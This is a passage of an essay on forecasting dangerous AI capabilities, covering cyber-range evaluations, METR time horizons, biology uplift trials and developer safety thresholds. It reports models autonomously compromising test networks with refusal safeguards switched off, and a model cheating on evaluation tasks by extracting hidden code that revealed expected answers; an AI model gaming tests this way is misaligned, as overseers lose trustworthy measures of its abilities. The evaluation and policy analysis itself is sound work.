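| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
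| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

(A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.)

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as a rapid advance since April. AISI had not seen models do original security research in its ranges before. In this test, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

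Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several ways the conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding to alarms. A set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They therefore began roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would, but without login details.

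Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies', so there was less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the same models might do better with a different set-up. The results are strong evidence that the Astra models can compromise a fairly secure network from inside, but much weaker evidence about whether they can break in from outside or avoid a security team.

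### Did partial progress give any warning?

Models made measurable progress on The Last Ones before any of them completed the attack. None had done so before April, so a tester who recorded only complete successes would have scored every model zero until then. But Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months before Mythos Preview, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

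A simple calculation shows how modest the underlying change could have been. Suppose that every step is equally hard and that a run ends at the first failure. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, then

average number of steps = *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³²

chance of completing the attack = *p*³²

An average of 16 steps implies a *p* of about 0.953, and an average of 22 implies about 0.976. The failure rate per step would have roughly halved, from 4.7 to 2.4 per cent, while the chance of completing the whole attack rose from 22 to 46 per cent.

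The actual success rates were 0 and 30 per cent. With only ten runs of each model, chance could explain the gap between these and the calculated rates, but some steps are probably also harder than others. If one late step stops almost every run, a model can complete many steps on average and still have almost no chance of completing the attack. The step count therefore showed that models were getting closer to completing the attack, but it couldn't be used to predict when one would succeed.

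AISI also has a graded measure that covers more tasks. Its narrow cyber suite consists of separate exercises, each with an estimate of how long an expert would take. AISI uses these to calculate the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete autonomously was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Anyone following these estimates would have known that AI hacking skills were improving quickly, but would have repeatedly underestimated the pace.

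By May the suite could no longer measure the best models properly. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all of them every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Once a model scores 100 per cent on the hardest tasks, a test cannot show how much harder a task it could solve, or how much better the next model is.

The warning before Zero Energy was less clear. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, although AISI notes that it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, gave both models 226 challenges of varying difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 (15 per cent) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38 per cent). On the range, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, where Sol had never succeeded.

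Irregular's graded result makes the improvement look less abrupt, but it would not have been enough for a forecast. Before anyone had tested GPT-6 Astra, forecasters had only Sol's 34 successes, which did not show how large the next improvement would be. Partial progress is also harder to score on a range without a planted route, because the designers cannot list the steps of an attack they have not thought of.

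Cost can still provide a graded measure of capability once models routinely succeed. A typical successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both models succeeded every time, so their success rates alone would not have shown this improvement. An attacker with a limited budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra.

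AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI has revised its forecasts upwards several times this year. But the results, like those on ARC-AGI-3, are weak evidence about scaling, because Sol and the Astra models may differ in much more than size.

### METR's time horizons

A measure that averages over many tasks should be smoother than the result of a single range, just as a model's total loss falls smoothly while it learns individual tokens in separate steps. METR, a research non-profit, publishes the best-known measure of this kind. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Length means the time a human expert takes, and AI agents are usually several times faster.

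METR calculates it as follows.

1. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead.
2. It gives a model six attempts at each task and checks the successful ones for cheating.
3. It fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

   chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

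   where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If *h* is 12 hours and *b* is 1, the model should succeed on 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and a third of 24-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not rule out success on dangerous tasks that take longer.

Since 2019, horizons have grown roughly exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. This record is much steadier than AISI's ranges.

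Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to make a forecast. In January 2026 the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave an 80 per cent chance that the figure would be below about 40. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she already considered her forecast much too low. By November the best models had a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, which was close to the top of her range.

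Her forecast was right about the direction, and its error came mostly from the doubling time. The table starts from five hours and extends the trend for 12 months.

| Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours |
| 4.2 months | 36 hours |
| 3.6 months | 50 hours |

A planner also cannot tell exactly how capable the best models are now. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the tasks it was then using. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a consistent error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable for estimating how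 fast models are improving than for estimating what a particular model can do.

Even the steady trend depends on the units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's time horizon could rise quickly from 3 to 30 minutes without much improvement in underlying skill.

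Cheating is another problem. METR (2026) detected more of it in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Sol's horizon depends heavily on whether runs with cheating count. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

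The trend would have predicted the result on The Last Ones fairly well. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February and the horizon doubled every four months, the best model in April should have managed 17-hour tasks about half the time. It is therefore not very surprising that a new model then completed a 20-hour attack in three of ten attempts. But this is hindsight, and it assumes that attacking a network is about as hard for AI as the average task in METR's collection. Horizons differ between kinds of work, and METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen.

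Averages can also jump. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index of ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from a graph that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on this index than Opus 4.6. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months, but this one took two. The paper's author had published a forecast shortly beforehand and had completely failed to anticipate the jump.

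### Biology and the limits of testing

Biological weapons have no equivalent of a cyber range, because nobody can safely let a model attempt the whole task. Developers have to infer the danger from tests of separate skills, experts' judgment and studies of how much a model helps people with harmless laboratory work.

Anthropic uses two thresholds. The lower one concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

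These two positions are compatible because Anthropic's judgment is about an existing model and Mowshowitz's doubt is about the next one. A test can correctly show that a model lacks an ability without showing how close the model is to having it. To measure closeness, the test needs a graded scale that gives weaker models different scores, and someone has to know which score corresponds to real danger. AISI could check its step counts against complete attacks, but biologists have nothing comparable for a novel weapon.

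A randomised trial illustrates the difficulty of forecasting dangerous capabilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports how 153 beginners performed on a set of tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 and others only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences could also have been due to chance.

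When so few people in either group finish, the all-or-nothing result cannot show a small benefit, so the results for individual tasks are more informative. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn beginners into competent biologists, but weak evidence about models released more than a year later, which have improved a great deal in other fields.

### Thresholds, intervals and safety margins

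Several AI developers have published frameworks that set out the precautions they will take when a model reaches a capability threshold. OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target from start to finish when given only a general goal. AISI believes its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

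A threshold like this describes a complete success, so a model that reaches it already has the dangerous ability. The warning has to come from a lower threshold or from an earlier version of the model. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, which was still unreleased, because the model's early test results were so strong.

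This was about three months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and it gave OpenAI time to strengthen its safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Testing an unreleased model can therefore protect the public from an ability that nobody forecast, as long as the developer keeps control of the model. But it gives other organisations much less time to repair their systems before similar abilities spread.

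A developer that tests at intervals also has to allow for what might happen between tests. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* did this by setting alert thresholds below the dangerous level, which are meant to go off if a model might reach that level before the next round of tests. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which the company has since rewritten, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin, which was wider than the gap between tests.

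The necessary margin depends on the pace of progress. The table shows how much the length of tasks that models can do would grow between tests.

| Doubling time | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |

Suppose a developer takes precautions once a model can do tasks half as long as the dangerous ones. This margin would have been enough for tests every six months under AISI's November 2025 estimate, but not under its revised estimate three months later. The calculation assumes a steady trend, and a sudden improvement like that of Mythos Preview would need an even wider margin.

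Another weakness of margins measured in compute is that a developer waiting for compute to grow fourfold could miss gains from post-training or better tools. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones twice as often as the one AISI tested first. It also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint could not complete. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can change its view of what the best AI can do.

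The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) covers more of these problems. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security asks companies with the most advanced models to do several things that bear on abrupt gains:

- They run lighter tests at trigger points during a model's life. They can define these by time, training compute, stage of development or the tools a model can use, among other things.
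- They define tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and estimate when they expect a model to exceed the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and they have to explain its assumptions.
- They keep a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

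The last provision is particularly useful because AISI and Cotra both underestimated progress in 2026, and it says a company with a similar record should widen its margin. But the code lets the company choose the size of the margin, which it has to weigh against the cost of delaying a product. The requirement to forecast also can't create a reliable method where none exists.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, appeared two months before AISI published its results for Mythos Preview. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose unnecessary or ineffective measures, but may act too late if they wait for firm evidence. It says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue as before or accelerate sharply. That is a reasonable summary of the evidence, but planners still have to decide how much to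 spend on each possibility.

Tests of partial skills could narrow the range. AISI's next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. This is rather like the hints that van Adrichem and colleagues gave to small models. With more starting points along the way, AISI could measure how much of a head start each model needs. A model that succeeds only from the last quarter of an attack would score zero on the full range, but the later starting points would distinguish it from one that always fails. Researchers would have to repeat this with several generations of models to find out whether the required head start shrinks predictably.

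### Complacency and fatalism

All-or-nothing scoring may explain a sudden rise in successful attacks, as a reader of Schaeffer and colleagues might argue, but the attacks do the same damage even if the model's skill at each step improved smoothly. If a company's managers conclude that a jump in the score is "only a metric", they will put off repairs that take months. Smooth progress on the individual steps is a reason to start those repairs earlier, because a model that scores zero on the whole attack can be close to succeeding.

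There are better reasons to doubt that high benchmark scores signal imminent danger. Critics cited by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks and that its release did not lead to a catastrophe. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at 80 per cent reliability, horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's figures about its own work, and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. Real work is less tidy than a test, and real attacks probably are too. A planner who treats every benchmark result as a sign of imminent disaster will waste money, and may restrict models that defenders could use to find and repair flaws.

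Nobody predicted the result on Zero Energy, but the record from 2026 still contained useful signals. Opus 4.6 got halfway through The Last Ones before any model finished it, time horizons grew rapidly, and OpenAI identified GPT-6 Astra as possibly Critical in early tests. None of these was enough to predict a date, but each was a reason to prepare sooner. Concluding that nobody can predict anything would be the opposite mistake. It would lead people either to give up on testing or to treat every new model as equally dangerous, and both have serious drawbacks.

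Planners can often act without knowing when a dangerous capability will arrive. If a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £20 million, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 5 per cent. For such decisions, the upper end of a forecast matters more than the middle. Someone who prepared in January for Cotra's central estimate of 24 hours would have been underprepared well before the end of the year. Preparing for 40 hours would have been about right.
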